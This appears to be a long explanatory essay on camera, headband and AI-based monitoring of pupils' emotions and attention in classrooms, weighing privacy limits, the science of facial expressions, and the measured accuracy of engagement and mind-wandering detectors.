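Some people accept monitoring within limits. He Shanyun, an education researcher at Zhejiang University, thinks pupils would perform less for the cameras if schools used the results only to analyse learning afterwards, not to reward or punish. He Tao would allow data on the quality of a whole class but not on individual students. *ClassMind* (2025), a study of AI feedback on teaching, recommends narrow purposes, on-device processing where feasible, access controlled by educators, and opt-in consent.

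Limiting these systems to voluntary use answers the argument from power, provided that students can refuse without being penalised or singled out. This is easier to arrange with a headband or a laptop camera than with a camera above the blackboard, which films everyone. Andrejevic and Selwyn point out that a face recognition system must scan a student's face before it can recognise that the student has opted out. Volunteers may also differ from other students. For example, if bored students are the ones who refuse, the class will look more attentive than it is.

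Reporting results only for the whole class keeps a teacher from confronting one pupil over a reading. But the software usually still has to examine each face, and McStay argues that groups can have a right to privacy too and that pupils who know they are being watched will still censor themselves. A class figure can also reveal one pupil's score. If a class of 30 has an exact average of 80, and the average rises to 81 when one pupil goes home and nothing else changes, that pupil's score was 30 × 80 − 29 × 81, or 51.

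Schools may not keep to the limit, either. The Hangzhou school's vice principal said that its system analysed groups, not individuals, yet ARTICLE 19 describes screens that graded pupils A, B or C and showed teachers who was inattentive. *Artificial Intelligence in Elementary STEM Education* proposes a safer design, in which a thermal sensor as coarse as 8 by 8 pixels produces scores only for zones of the room. If seats are fixed and zones are small, even those scores might be traceable to two or three children.

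Keeping images on a local computer reduces the risk of leaks and stops a company from reusing them, but it doesn't limit the conclusions drawn from them. The system in *Dimension-Specific Imbalance and an Adaptive Hybrid Label Strategy* (2026) stores no video and sends no faces elsewhere, but it still shows the instructor how each student's engagement, boredom, confusion and frustration changed over the lesson. Students appear under anonymous numbers, and the instructor controls the list that links the numbers to students.

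The software in *Can LLMs Reason About Attention?* (2026) extracts body poses and gaze direction from each video frame for a language model to interpret, then immediately discards the frame. Xie and colleagues give students random ten-digit numbers but keep the weekly scores on which they base seating plans. The principal in Hangzhou likewise defended his school's system by saying that it kept only behavioural information and not the video, although a school would base any penalty on that information.

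One option is to show the system's readings only to the teacher or only to the student. Showing them only to the student gives the school no new power and answers most of the objections about marks and trust. Those objections are harder to answer if the readings go to the teacher, who grades the student.

Students in the experiment by Han and colleagues preferred a hint on their own screen to a visit from a teacher. Asked whether they would feel anxious, they gave an average agreement of 2.22 out of 5 for the hint and 3.84 for the visit when nobody mentioned sensing. When they knew that a system was reading their gaze or face, the averages rose to 3.93 and 4.50, so even a private hint made most of them uneasy. Students always saw the videos without sensing first, which may explain part of the rise. Han and colleagues recommend giving students private feedback before involving a teacher, and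 letting them control their consent as they go.

Keeping readings out of students' marks removes the most direct penalty, but a teacher who has seen a reading may still be influenced by it when deciding a participation mark or writing a reference. The limit is also easy to reverse. An associate professor at a university in Shaanxi told China Newsweek that his university monitors its multimedia classrooms but does not use the data for student marks, staff pay or promotion. He explained that it had issued no rules for doing so, which is weaker protection than a rule against it. In Hangzhou, the managers promised that readings would not affect academic evaluations, but the vice principal told another newspaper that he could not yet discuss whether they would.

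The limits also remove some of the benefit supporters hope for. A class average cannot direct a teacher to a particular pupil the way Lumilo's alerts did. A private prompt from a tutoring program satisfies nearly all the limits, but trials of such prompts gave mixed results. McStay considers no version acceptable under "current and near future social values". Andrejevic and Selwyn leave open whether anyone could reshape the technology for better purposes, and worry that schools will get children used to being identified automatically everywhere else.

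### The questions that divide them

No experiment will persuade someone who believes that a school should never read a pupil's feelings. Much of the remaining disagreement turns on facts:

- Can software tell what an individual student feels or is attending to? Supporters think it can do so well enough to be useful.
- Do students learn more when teachers or tutoring programs receive real readings? Supporters expect a gain that justifies the intrusion, and opponents expect little or none.
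- Do students who know about the monitoring perform for it or hide their confusion, and does this wear off? Opponents expect lasting harm. People in the middle expect much less of it when no marks are at stake.
- Can students refuse without suffering for it? The middle position needs them to be able to.
- Are software readings fairer than a teacher's own impressions, especially for students whose faces or habits are unusual?
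- Do schools keep the data within the limits they first announce? If they usually do not, the middle position amounts in practice to full monitoring with a delay.

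## Whether a face shows what a student feels

Software that labels a pupil "happy" or "sad" from a camera image relies on the older idea that feelings show on the face in a regular way. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, call this the common view. It holds that each of about six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) has a characteristic expression. On this view, angry people scowl, happy people smile, sad people frown, and frightened people gasp with wide eyes. Classroom systems that sort faces into seven expressions usually use these six plus "neutral".

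Charles Darwin proposed most of these faces in 1872, drawing on an anatomist's sketches and a neurologist's photographs. From the 1960s the American psychologist Paul Ekman and others tested them by showing photographs to people around the world. Scientists in this tradition expect some variation around each typical face, such as the scowl for anger, and explain larger departures by social rules about what to show. But they think the typical face is regular enough to identify the emotion, and software companies adopted that claim. In 2018 Microsoft's website described emotions as "universally communicated with particular facial expressions".

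### Four tests for a scowl

Someone who concludes from a scowl that a person is angry is inferring a cause from an effect that could have other causes. Barrett and four colleagues from psychology, neuroscience and computer science set out four tests that this inference has to pass. They spent two years reviewing more than 1,000 studies, and Barrett told The Verge that they had not been sure they would agree.

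Reliability is how often people make the expected face when they feel an emotion. On the scale Barrett and colleagues used, 70 to 90 percent is strong evidence for the common view, 40 to 69 percent is moderate and 20 to 39 percent is weak. They adapted the scale from a 1999 paper co-written by Dacher Keltner, a Berkeley psychologist who is now one of Barrett's main opponents. An analysis pooling 76 studies and 4,487 participants found the expected face in 22 percent of emotional episodes on average, and in no more than 35 percent for any single emotion. Barrett told The Verge that people scowl when they are angry less than 30 percent of the time.

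A study that filmed families at home for four days found that children scowled in 16 percent of the situations that researchers classed as angry, such as quarrels with siblings, and raised their voices in 42 percent. The researchers inferred the anger from the situation, so some of the children may not have been angry.

Specificity is the extent to which a facial expression occurs with one emotion and not with others. Most studies never recorded how often people scowled when they were not angry, so Barrett and colleagues could give no overall figure and instead describe individual failures. Only 25 of 119 winning judo fighters produced the smile that raises the cheeks, which many psychologists regard as the sign of real joy. Interacting with an audience predicted that smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

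People also scowl when they are confused or concentrating, so a system that monitors pupils could mistake either state for anger. Keltner and his colleagues have proposed typical faces for more than a dozen other states. Their confused face has furrowed brows, as their angry face does, and their bored face has drooping eyelids and a tilted head, which a tired pupil might also have.

Generalisability is whether the pattern holds across people, cultures and settings. Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured the spontaneous facial movements of people in small, remote societies during emotional events. Researchers had instead asked such people to interpret photographs of faces. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpreted the wide-eyed, gasping face, which supposedly shows fear, as a threat. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports little evidence of universal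 emotion perception among the Hadza of northern Tanzania. Agreement with the common view is highest when participants must pick an emotion from a short list, because the list leaves out answers such as "puzzled" or "determined".

Validity is whether the person really has the feeling. Barrett and colleagues found almost no study that addressed this, because there is no independent measure of emotion to check the face against. Skin conductance, which some classroom researchers record with wristbands, can rise, fall or stay the same when a person is angry. Researchers therefore rely on what participants report, what observers judge, or what they assume a film clip makes people feel. European legislators later borrowed three of the four criteria to justify restricting emotion recognition.

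### Why a face has to pass both of the first two tests

In the example below, a camera captures 2,000 faces, of which 100 belong to angry people. The 30 percent in the first column is close to the measured figure for scowling, and the other rates are invented.

| Angry people who scowl | Other people who scowl | Scowls from angry people | Scowls from others | Chance that a scowling person is angry |
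|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8% | 30 | 152 | 16% |
| 90% | 8% | 90 | 152 | 37% |
| 30% | 1% | 30 | 19 | 61% |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 19 | 83% |

If almost every angry person scowled but 8 percent of everyone else did too, most scowls would still come from people who were not angry. If hardly anyone else scowled but only 30 percent of angry people did, a scowl would be evidence of anger, but the camera would miss 70 of the 100 angry people. Only the last row would be much use to a teacher.

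The result also depends on the base rate, the share of people who really are angry. If 20 of the 2,000 faces belonged to angry people instead of 100, the chance in the last row would fall from 83 percent to about 48 percent, even with the same software.

### What professional actors do with their faces

Barrett's group then tested the common view on people whose job is to convey emotion. Earlier experiments often gave ordinary people one bare cue, such as a cousin's death, which encourages a stock expression, according to Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements–and neither can AI*. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) used 604 published photographs of 155 actors. The actors had worked from detailed scenes, such as one in which a biker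 leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley.

The researchers asked 839 people to read the scenes without the photographs and rate how strongly each evoked 13 emotions. They assigned each scene to the emotion with the highest rating. Three trained coders, who did not use software, recorded which facial muscles had moved in each photograph. The researchers then compared each face with the one that the common view predicts for its scene:

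match = 2 × movements in both faces / total movements in the two faces

If an actor made four movements and the predicted face had five, with two in common, the match score would be 4/9, or 0.44. The researchers counted 0.4 as moderate and 0.7 as strong.

Only fear, happiness and surprise reached even moderate reliability and specificity, with typical matches of 0.44, 0.50 and 0.44 respectively. Awe also reached moderate reliability, but this was based on two photographs. Actors scowled in about 30 percent of angry scenes, and half of all scowls came from scenes of other emotions. Faces were less distinctive in the most intense scenes. Across the nine emotions that the researchers could score for specificity, the average share of matching faces that came from the wrong kind of scene rose from 58 percent to 77 percent. Le Mau and colleagues suggest that intense scenes evoke several emotions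 at once.

The scowl figures give a rough idea of the first row of the table. Anger accounted for 128 of the 604 scenes, and about 38 of those, or 30 percent, had scowls. About 38 of the other 476 scenes, or 8 percent, also had scowls. A scowl in this collection therefore raised the chance of anger from 21 percent to about 50 percent. In a lesson where 5 percent of pupils were angry, the same scowl would raise the chance only to about 16 percent.

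In a further test, new participants rated the faces alone or together with their scenes. Ratings of the scene alone predicted the combined rating better (an average correlation of 0.74) than ratings of the face alone did (0.56). People who both see a face and know what has happened rely more on what has happened. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett illustrates this with an easily misread close-up of Serena Williams's face, in triumph after beating her sister at the 2008 US Open.

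The actors study also has weaknesses. It used still photographs, which do not show the timing of each expression, and all of its scenes and actors came from one North American setting. The coders could not record the head and eye positions that belong to four of the 13 predicted faces, including pride and shame, so the researchers estimated those matches by simulation. Nobody knows what the actors felt, so the study cannot meet the test of validity either. It does undermine the claim that a person who wants to convey anger will normally scowl.

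### The other side's evidence

When Barrett criticised the theory in The New York Times in 2014, Dacher Keltner co-wrote a reply in HuffPost. It argued that nearly 200 replications had found that people in very different cultures match the same emotion words to the same faces. People in rural India and the United States had also given similar answers, it argued, when they used their own words instead of choosing from a list. It also cited more than 100 studies that had measured spontaneous expressions, and others that had linked particular faces to particular changes in the body.

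Some of this evidence has held up badly. Labelling studies show what people think a posed face means, not what the person was feeling. The later pooled analysis of spontaneous faces produced the 22 percent figure, and Barrett and colleagues cite reviews of hundreds of experiments that found no bodily pattern regularly tied to one emotion. The reply also relied on a well-known experiment by Ekman and a colleague, in which Japanese and American subjects showed the expected faces in private and different ones in public. A classroom is a public place, so even that result gives little support to companies selling cameras to schools.

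Keltner and Alan Cowen, who worked with him at Berkeley, have since moved away from the six-emotion list. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, reports that they and two colleagues argued for more than 20 emotions in an article published alongside the 2019 review. They held that people express these emotions through voice and body as well as the face, in ways that vary with culture and situation. If they are right, software that sorts faces into seven categories misses most of what people express.

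Their largest study, published in Nature, tested whether particular facial expressions went with particular occasions, such as weddings or sporting competitions. Researchers at Berkeley and Google used a neural network to classify expressions in some 6 million YouTube clips from 144 countries, according to Technology Networks' *The 16 Facial Expressions Most Commonly Shared Around the World*. The paper, *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021), found that each of 16 kinds of expression was associated with its own set of contexts, and that these associations were 70 percent preserved across 12 world regions.

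Yasmin Anwar, writing for the University of California, summarised this finding by saying that people from different cultures share about 70 percent of the expressions they use in response to situations. The study shows that facial behaviour follows social occasions in similar ways around the world, which is strong evidence against the idea that expressions are arbitrary local customs. The figure does not mean that a face reveals the right emotion 70 percent of the time, because nobody asked the people in the clips what they felt.

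Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, had 5,833 people in six countries copy facial expressions from photographs and rate what the expressions conveyed. They found 28 dimensions of meaning. This too is evidence about what people read into faces.

The study closest to the classroom question, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024), asked people what they felt. It collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching 2,185 short videos, such as births, accidents and practical jokes, and had viewers choose from 34 emotions to describe their reactions. The average of many viewers' expressions predicted the average feeling a video produced, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. With a single viewer's recording, the correlation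 fell to 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan.

Even the lower figures do not show how well a person's face reveals their feelings, because the researchers compared each recording with what other people reported feeling. The faces in the study were also unusually expressive. After some people in a pilot mentioned holding back their reactions, the researchers added the on-screen instruction "Use your face expressively", which students in a lecture do not get.

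### One pupil in one lesson

The two camps disagree less about the data than about how to describe it. A post titled *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* observes that the correlations between situations and faces are above zero but well below perfect, so faces carry some emotional information but are not conclusive. A school needs to know how often an alert about a particular child would be correct, not which theory of emotion is right.

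Barrett's evidence gives good reason to doubt such alerts, but it does not prove that any one pupil's face is uninformative, because averages across strangers can hide one person's regular habits. A teacher who has taught a girl for two years may know that she bites her lip when she is lost, and software that learned her habits might detect this too. The review also concentrated on six emotions because other states had far fewer studies. Boredom and confusion, which teachers most want to know about, are among the least studied.

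Cowen and Keltner's evidence is better suited to groups. A single American viewer's recording in the 2024 study captured 14.5 percent of the relevant variation in expression, and a single Japanese viewer's captured 3.1 percent. The rest was individual variation, which tends to cancel out when researchers average many people. The researchers give a formula for this, where r² is the share captured by one recording and N is the number of people:

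share captured by N people = 1 / (1 + (1 − r²) / (N × r²))

For 30 American viewers the formula gives about 84 percent, and for 30 Japanese viewers about 49 percent. This is the best scientific support for a camera that reports only on the class as a whole. But these viewers were all reacting to the same striking video, while pupils doing sums at their own pace may each be feeling something different, for different reasons.

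### From faces to software

A program that names emotions can make mistakes both in detecting facial movements and in inferring a feeling from them. In 2019, software was good at detecting movements mainly in the laboratory, where it agreed with expert coders more than 90 percent of the time on well-lit, front-facing, posed pictures. In a 2017 contest with 38 algorithms and a million training images, accuracy on everyday pictures was below 83 percent. Detection will keep improving, but even perfect detection would not show whether a lowered brow means anger, confusion or concentration.

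Developers often train and test emotion recognition programs on posed faces. People in different countries who are asked to show anger or fear produce the expected faces much more regularly than people who are actually angry or afraid. Barrett and colleagues conclude that poses record shared beliefs about faces. A program trained on poses learns those beliefs, so it can score well on a test that uses more poses even if it can't recognize what people feel.

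In *A Real-Time Deep Learning Framework for Classroom Facial Expression Recognition*, Nand, Shaikh Ali and colleagues (2026) present a system meant to help teachers follow pupils' moods, but they trained it on CK+, a standard collection of face pictures, rather than on pupils. They assume that emotions are inborn and unaffected by culture, race or education. They also describe the CK+ pictures as coming from a surveillance camera, whereas Le Mau and colleagues describe them as directed poses.

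The 99.34 percent accuracy in the abstract is the score on the pictures used for training. On 292 pictures held back from training, the system got 90 percent right. It found 97 percent of the happy and surprised faces but only 68 percent of the fearful and sad ones. Even the 90 percent is probably too high, because the developers compared eight networks by their scores on held-back pictures from the same collection. They also do not report keeping each person's pictures entirely in the training set or entirely in the held-back set.

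The bigger problem for a school is that the system's only labels are anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It has no label for bored, confused or neutral, so it would have to assign one of these seven emotions to a pupil listening with a blank face. Nand and colleagues conclude that their system can accurately recognise students' emotions, but recommend that future studies collect expressions in an actual classroom.

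Using classroom footage, as Nguyen and colleagues did in Hanoi, would avoid posed expressions, but observers would still have to label the video. If they rely on the common view that a face shows what a person feels, the software learns that view from their labels.

A simple case shows how far agreement with observers can be from being right about the pupil. Suppose observers judge correctly whether a pupil is bored 60 percent of the time, and software agrees with the observers 90 percent of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the software is right when both are right, or when it disagrees with an observer who is wrong:

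0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

Developers could truthfully report 90 percent accuracy for a program that is right about what a pupil feels 58 percent of the time, when a coin toss would be right half the time.

### Race, culture and age

These errors affect some groups more than others. Lauren Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, ran official photographs of 400 professional basketball players through two commercial products. Face++, from a Chinese company, rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled equally. Microsoft's product rated Black players as more contemptuous when the expression was ambiguous. Both companies may have changed their software since then, so the exact gaps may be out of date. The bias is likely to persist wherever developers train on labels from people who see more anger in Black faces. In a school, it would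 lead to more alerts about Black pupils who were doing nothing unusual.

Culture changes how strongly people show a feeling. When Cowen and colleagues trained a model on American viewers and applied it to Japanese ones, or the reverse, its predictions got worse. Japanese viewers showed some emotions, including joy and disgust, much less intensely. Adjusting for each country's typical intensity restored most of the accuracy. That correction works when the developer knows which group a face belongs to and has plenty of data on that group. A class in London or Toronto may include pupils from twenty countries. Software that sorted them by origin to apply the correction would create a new problem.

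Most of the evidence comes from adults, but researchers who filmed 7- to 9-year-olds discussing conflicts over homework, chores and bedtime with their mothers also found that the expected expressions did not reliably accompany each emotion and were not specific to it. People born blind pose the standard negative expressions less consistently than sighted people and often make unusual head and eye movements. Software trained on sighted adults has no good basis for interpreting either group's expressions.

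### Models that can take in the context

Multimodal models, which process images, sound and text together, can use a pupil's words, the task on the desk and what happened a minute ago along with the face. The actors study suggests that this context provides most of the information. Such a model might recognise that a scowl over a long-division problem is probably concentration, which older classifiers cannot do because they process only a cropped face.

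The ability to use context also makes these models hard to test. A model given the information that a teacher has just handed back a failed exam could label the whole class "sad" without analysing anyone's face, and would often be right. To find out whether the face adds anything, researchers would have to give the model the context alone, the face alone and both together, as Le Mau and colleagues did with people. A system that uses pupils' words and marks would also have to collect far more about them than a camera that counts smiles.

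### What would vindicate the software

The evidence would have to come from ordinary pupils in ordinary lessons. Researchers would interrupt them at random moments, ask what they were feeling, and promise that no teacher would see the answers. Pupils cannot always name their feelings and may not be honest about them, so the researchers would also have to check how consistent the answers were. There is currently no better standard than pupils' own reports, and if software could not match them, there would be little reason to think it could identify pupils' feelings better than their teachers can.

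In a good test, the developers would stop changing the program beforehand and run it on pupils, schools and countries that were not in its training data. They would report how often it detected boredom or confusion and how often it flagged pupils who felt neither, with separate figures by race, age and disability. They would also compare it with a teacher's guess and with a prediction made without faces, such as one based on the subject and the time of day.

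Alerts about individual pupils would need a low rate of false alarms to be trustworthy. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pupils are confused and the software finds 80 of them. For four out of five alerts to be correct, it can wrongly flag only 20 of the other 900 pupils, or about 2 percent. By comparison, the actors, who were trying to convey emotions, scowled in roughly 8 percent of the scenes that were not about anger.

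Reports on a whole class might pass a more modest test. Researchers would check whether the average reading for each part of a lesson matched the average of what pupils privately reported, and whether it matched more closely than a two-question poll at the end. The 2024 study makes success plausible for moments that affect everyone the same way, such as a joke or a confusing explanation.

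## Whether attention can be measured from outside

In one way, attention is easier to detect than emotion. A camera can record pupils sleeping, using a phone or turning round to talk, and recognising these behaviours doesn't require a theory of facial expressions. But a pupil can look at the blackboard while thinking about lunch, or out of the window while listening closely. Cameras record only what psychologists call overt attention, the direction of the eyes and head, and not covert attention, the direction of the mind.

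Observers can check from the video whether software has correctly identified a sleeping pupil, but they need the pupil's own account to check whether it has detected mind wandering. Bühler, Bozkir and colleagues (2024) explain in *From the Lab to the Wild* that no brain or behavioural signal yet measures mind wandering objectively and reliably. Researchers therefore interrupt people at intervals to ask where their attention was, or ask them to report each time they notice it has drifted.

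### What each signal picks up and misses

The simplest sign of attention is the angle of the head, which software can estimate even when a pupil is too far away for eye tracking. The angle shows roughly which way a pupil is facing, but not why. A pupil looking down may be taking notes, reading the textbook, using a phone or falling asleep. Hamza and colleagues admit that their sleep detector may report pupils as drowsy when they are simply looking down. Chinese universities that count raised heads use the same sign to measure attention across a whole room.

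Gaze is more informative, because an eye tracker records where the eyes land and how long they stay there, and both change when a reader stops following the text. But eye movements depend heavily on the task, so a detector trained on people reading may not work on people watching a lecture. Trackers also have to be close to the student, while a classroom camera may be ten metres away. Bühler and colleagues say that even an ordinary webcam cannot record details such as how long each jump of the eyes lasts. Students can also listen without looking at the speaker.

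A camera can detect pupils slumping, raising their hands or turning to a neighbour if it has a clear view past desks and other pupils, but posture does not show what neighbours are talking about. He Shanyun, the education researcher, told Sixth Tone that it would be unfair to class two students as distracted if they were discussing the teacher's question.

Software that rates engagement from the face uses the eyelids, brows, mouth and tilt of the head. *The Faces of Engagement*, an influential early study by Whitehill, Serpell and colleagues, examined which features led one of their programs to rate a student as very engaged. The strongest was an upright head. The next was a raised upper lip, which may have been an error caused by students putting a hand over their mouths. Open eyes also raised the rating, though a daydreaming pupil can easily keep their head upright and their eyes open.

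An EEG headband detects electrical activity from the brain, which a camera cannot, but it does not show what the wearer is thinking about. A pupil planning the weekend may be making enough mental effort to get a high attention score.

### Software that copies an observer

Whitehill and colleagues filmed 34 American undergraduates playing demanding memory and logic games on an iPad. Raters watched the footage without sound and scored how engaged each student appeared, from 1 to 4. The researchers told them not to guess what was going on in the student's mind, so a still picture of a student blinking counted as "not engaged at all".

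The raters agreed with each other only moderately. Cohen's kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Among seven raters, kappa was 0.56 for still pictures and 0.68 for ten-second clips. Between two raters judging one-minute clips, it was only 0.39, partly because a student's engagement often changed within the minute.

The software's ratings of students it had not trained on had a correlation of 0.50 with the raters' average, compared with 0.71 for a single human rater. All of those students attended a historically Black college. When the researchers applied the software to eight white and Asian-American students in California, the correlation fell to 0.36.

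Students who often looked very engaged did better on a test at the end, and the human ratings predicted that score about as well as a test at the start did. But neither the human ratings nor the software's correlated significantly with how much students improved. The ratings correlated even more strongly with the first test, so they may partly have reflected which students were already good at the game. Whitehill and colleagues suggest that an effect on learning was hard to find in a short laboratory session with motivated students, and their analysis covered only 21 people.

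In *Multimodal Engagement Analysis from Facial Videos in the Classroom*, Sümer, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied ordinary lessons at a German secondary school. They filmed 128 pupils in 47 lessons and analysed 15 who appeared often and were clearly visible. Two raters watched each pupil and used a joystick to rate engagement from −2 (disrupting the lesson) to +2 (very active involvement). The software then classified each second of a pupil's engagement as low, medium or high, without having trained on that pupil.

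The software's best AUC score was 0.62 for pupils in grade 8 and 0.72 for those in grade 12. AUC is roughly the chance that the software ranks a more engaged moment above a less engaged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Head angle worked better than facial expression in grade 12 and about as well in grade 8.

These scores are too low for alerts about individual pupils, and the conditions were favourable. The pupils were easy to film, and the researchers used only the parts of lessons in which the teacher was addressing the class. Sümer and colleagues meant their software to save researchers and teacher trainers time in analysing video, where a person can check the result.

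An earlier study by some of the same researchers, in university statistics seminars, also tested students on what they had learned. Human ratings of engagement predicted the test scores. The software's ratings agreed fairly well with the human ones, but their correlation with the test scores was only 0.08. The software may have reproduced the part of the raters' judgement that had least to do with learning. It could analyse only 30 of the 52 students, because classmates, laptops and water bottles hid too many faces, and with so small a sample the results could be due to chance.

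Software does better at detecting visible behaviour. In *Using video to automatically detect learner affect in computer-enabled classrooms* (2016), Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues detected whether students were on task with an AUC of 0.816. Accuracy held up from day to day, though it varied more between groups of students. But teachers can often see such behaviour themselves. Wang Peidong, the principal of a Beijing school that tested Hanwang's cameras, scoffed to Sixth Tone at the idea that a teacher needs AI to notice a sleeping student.

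### Minds that wander

Studies of mind wandering come closer to testing covert attention because they use students' reports of their own thoughts. *Automatic Detection of Mind Wandering from Video* (Bosch and D'Mello, 2021) used facial video of people who reported their own lapses while reading in a laboratory, and of pupils who answered prompts while using a tutoring program in class.

Researchers usually report these results as an F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct (P) with the share of wandering episodes that the software catches (R):

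F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

For example, the software would score 0.41 if 41 percent of its alarms were correct and it caught 41 percent of the episodes. Bühler and colleagues collected the following scores from earlier work. The last column shows where each detector's score falls between chance (0 percent) and perfection (100 percent).

| Signal and setting | F1 | Gain over chance |
|---|---|---|
| Facial video, reading in a laboratory | 0.48 | 25% |
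| Facial video, tutoring program in class | 0.41 | 20% |
| Facial video, lectures watched at home | 0.36 | 15% |
| Eye tracker, tutoring program in class | 0.49 | 34% |
| Gaze estimated by webcam, reading outside the laboratory | 0.25 | 9% |

Every detector did better than chance, so faces and eyes carry some information about whether someone's mind is wandering. But the detectors tend to score lower outside the laboratory, and most of their alarms are probably false.

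In a harder test, Bühler and colleagues trained software on 135 people in the United States reading in a laboratory, then tested it on 15 students in Korea watching a lecture at home. It scored 0.35, nearly matching earlier software trained on home viewers. This is good evidence that the signal transfers between countries and tasks, although it is weak in both settings.

Eye trackers have the best record in real classrooms. In *Automated gaze-based mind wandering detection during computerized learning in classrooms*, Hutt, Krasich and colleagues detected mind wandering with an F1 of 0.59 on recorded data from 135 high-school students. When they ran the detector live with 39 new students, the F1 fell to 0.40, compared with 0.24 for chance. They attribute the drop to how the live system handled missing data, which every classroom will produce.

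Students do not always know that their minds have wandered. *Detecting aware and unaware mind wandering during lecture viewing* reports a study that interrupted viewers 15 times to ask whether their minds had wandered and whether they had realised it. The best detector got 20 percent of the way from chance to perfect detection for lapses that viewers had noticed, but only 14 percent for those they had not. An alert would be most useful for the unnoticed lapses, because students who know their minds have wandered can return to the lesson without one.

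### Headbands in the lecture hall

Harvard's *BrainCo's FOCUS Headband* describes electrodes that detect signals with a precision of about a microvolt, and an algorithm that the company says it has refined hundreds of thousands of times. Neither shows that the headband's score measures focus. The algorithm defines focus as a number computed from the signal, so testing the score would require comparing it with independent evidence, such as wearers' reports of what they were thinking about.

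*Individualized pattern recognition for detecting mind wandering from EEG during live lectures* made that kind of comparison, and its software detected mind wandering with an average accuracy of 80 to 83 percent. Each person needed a separate model because the brain patterns that went with mind wandering differed greatly between listeners. This is the most encouraging result for EEG in a real lecture, but it counts against any headband that uses one formula for everybody. To build such models, a school would first have to interrupt each pupil many times to collect examples of attention and inattention. Age may be a further complication, since *Real-Time Attention Monitoring System for Classroom* notes that EEG signals vary between age groups.

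The accuracy figure also needs a comparison. If listeners' minds wandered 30 percent of the time, a program that always answered "attentive" would be right 70 percent of the time.

### General-purpose models

Schools no longer need a specially trained detector, because they can send a picture to a vision-language model and ask how engaged the students are. Goyal, Shah and Rao (2026), in *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition*, tested five general-purpose models this way, without training them for the task.

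The test on individual students used DAiSEE, a public collection of 9,068 ten-second webcam clips of 112 people taking online lessons, each labeled with one of four engagement levels. Programs trained on DAiSEE usually choose the right level 55 to 65 percent of the time. The general-purpose models, which received one frame from each of 300 clips, scored at most 39 percent, and their highest kappa was 0.10. Always choosing the most common level would have scored 35 percent.

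Small changes in the question made a large difference to the scores. One model, LLaVA, scored 5 percent with a short question and 39 percent when the researchers asked it to describe the student first. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was given the same question and picture three times, it gave the same answer every time for only 68 percent of the pictures.

Goyal and colleagues also looked inside CLIP, an older model that matches pictures with descriptions. It grouped the frames by student and by visual features such as lighting and background, not by engagement.

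The models did much better on 1,168 pictures of whole classrooms. CLIP reached a kappa of 0.60 and GPT-4o 0.58. Goyal and colleagues suggest that schools should analyse the scene rather than the individual. The result supports that advice less strongly than it seems to, because the researchers calculated the engagement labels from visible acts, and nobody judged how engaged the classes were. They gave students 0 points for using a phone or bowing the head, 1 for leaning over the table, 2 for reading or writing and 3 for raising a hand, then averaged the points across the class.

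GPT-4o did best when its instructions included nearly the same scheme. It identified what students were doing and applied the rule it was given. More than half of the pictures had the top label, which requires at least three-quarters of the labelled students to have a hand up. GPT-4o can recognise a room full of raised hands, but that is far from measuring attention.

All five models were old by the time the paper appeared. CLIP dates from 2021 and GPT-4o from 2024, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. They can probably infer that a bent head and a moving pen mean note-taking. Video would also help, since a single frame may catch a blink. Whitehill and colleagues found that averaging a rater's scores for 40 frames came close to the same rater's score for the whole clip. But even a more capable model would get very little evidence from a silent pupil with a neutral face.

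### Why an accuracy above 90 percent can mean little

Suppose that 4 pupils in a class of 40 are inattentive. A detector catches 80 percent of inattentive pupils and wrongly flags 20 percent of the others. It will correctly flag about 3 pupils (0.8 × 4 = 3.2) and wrongly flag about 7 (0.2 × 36 = 7.2):

share of flags that are correct = 3.2 / (3.2 + 7.2) ≈ 31%

If a teacher acted on every flag, more than two thirds of the challenges would go to attentive pupils. If the detector checked the class once a minute and its errors were random, each attentive pupil would be falsely flagged about eight times in a 40-minute lesson. If 12 pupils were inattentive instead of 4, about 63 percent of the same detector's flags would be correct.

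The detector classifies 80 percent of the pupils correctly, but a program that never flagged anybody would classify 90 percent correctly and be useless. The problem is worse in the DAiSEE dataset, where only 88 of the 1,784 test clips have one of the two lower engagement levels. A program that called every student engaged would be 95 percent accurate at telling engaged students from disengaged ones.

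A high score may also result from labels based on the same signs the software detects. Gülen and Göktaş, in *Facial Expression Recognition for Investigating Attention and Affective States*, cite a system that predicted attention with 99.75 percent accuracy from signs such as posture and phone use. If its developers had labelled students as inattentive whenever they held a phone, the software would only have had to detect phones. Hamza and colleagues report 97.42 percent for sleep detection on 96 test pictures. That figure measures how well the software finds students labelled as asleep, not whether those students were asleep.

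Another common problem is that the same people appear in the training and test data. A program can then learn to recognise each person and repeat their usual label. Imagine a class of ten in which eight pupils are attentive in 95 percent of their clips and the other two are inattentive in 90 percent of theirs. A program that recognised faces and knew nothing about attention would score:

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 90% = 94%

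The way CLIP grouped its pictures shows that this danger is realistic. *Real-time estimation of overt attention from dynamic features of the face* gives a measured example of the gap. Its software estimated how closely a student's eye movements matched those of other students watching the same video. The estimates explained 38 percent of the variation in new data from people the software had been trained on, but only 26 to 30 percent in data from new people.

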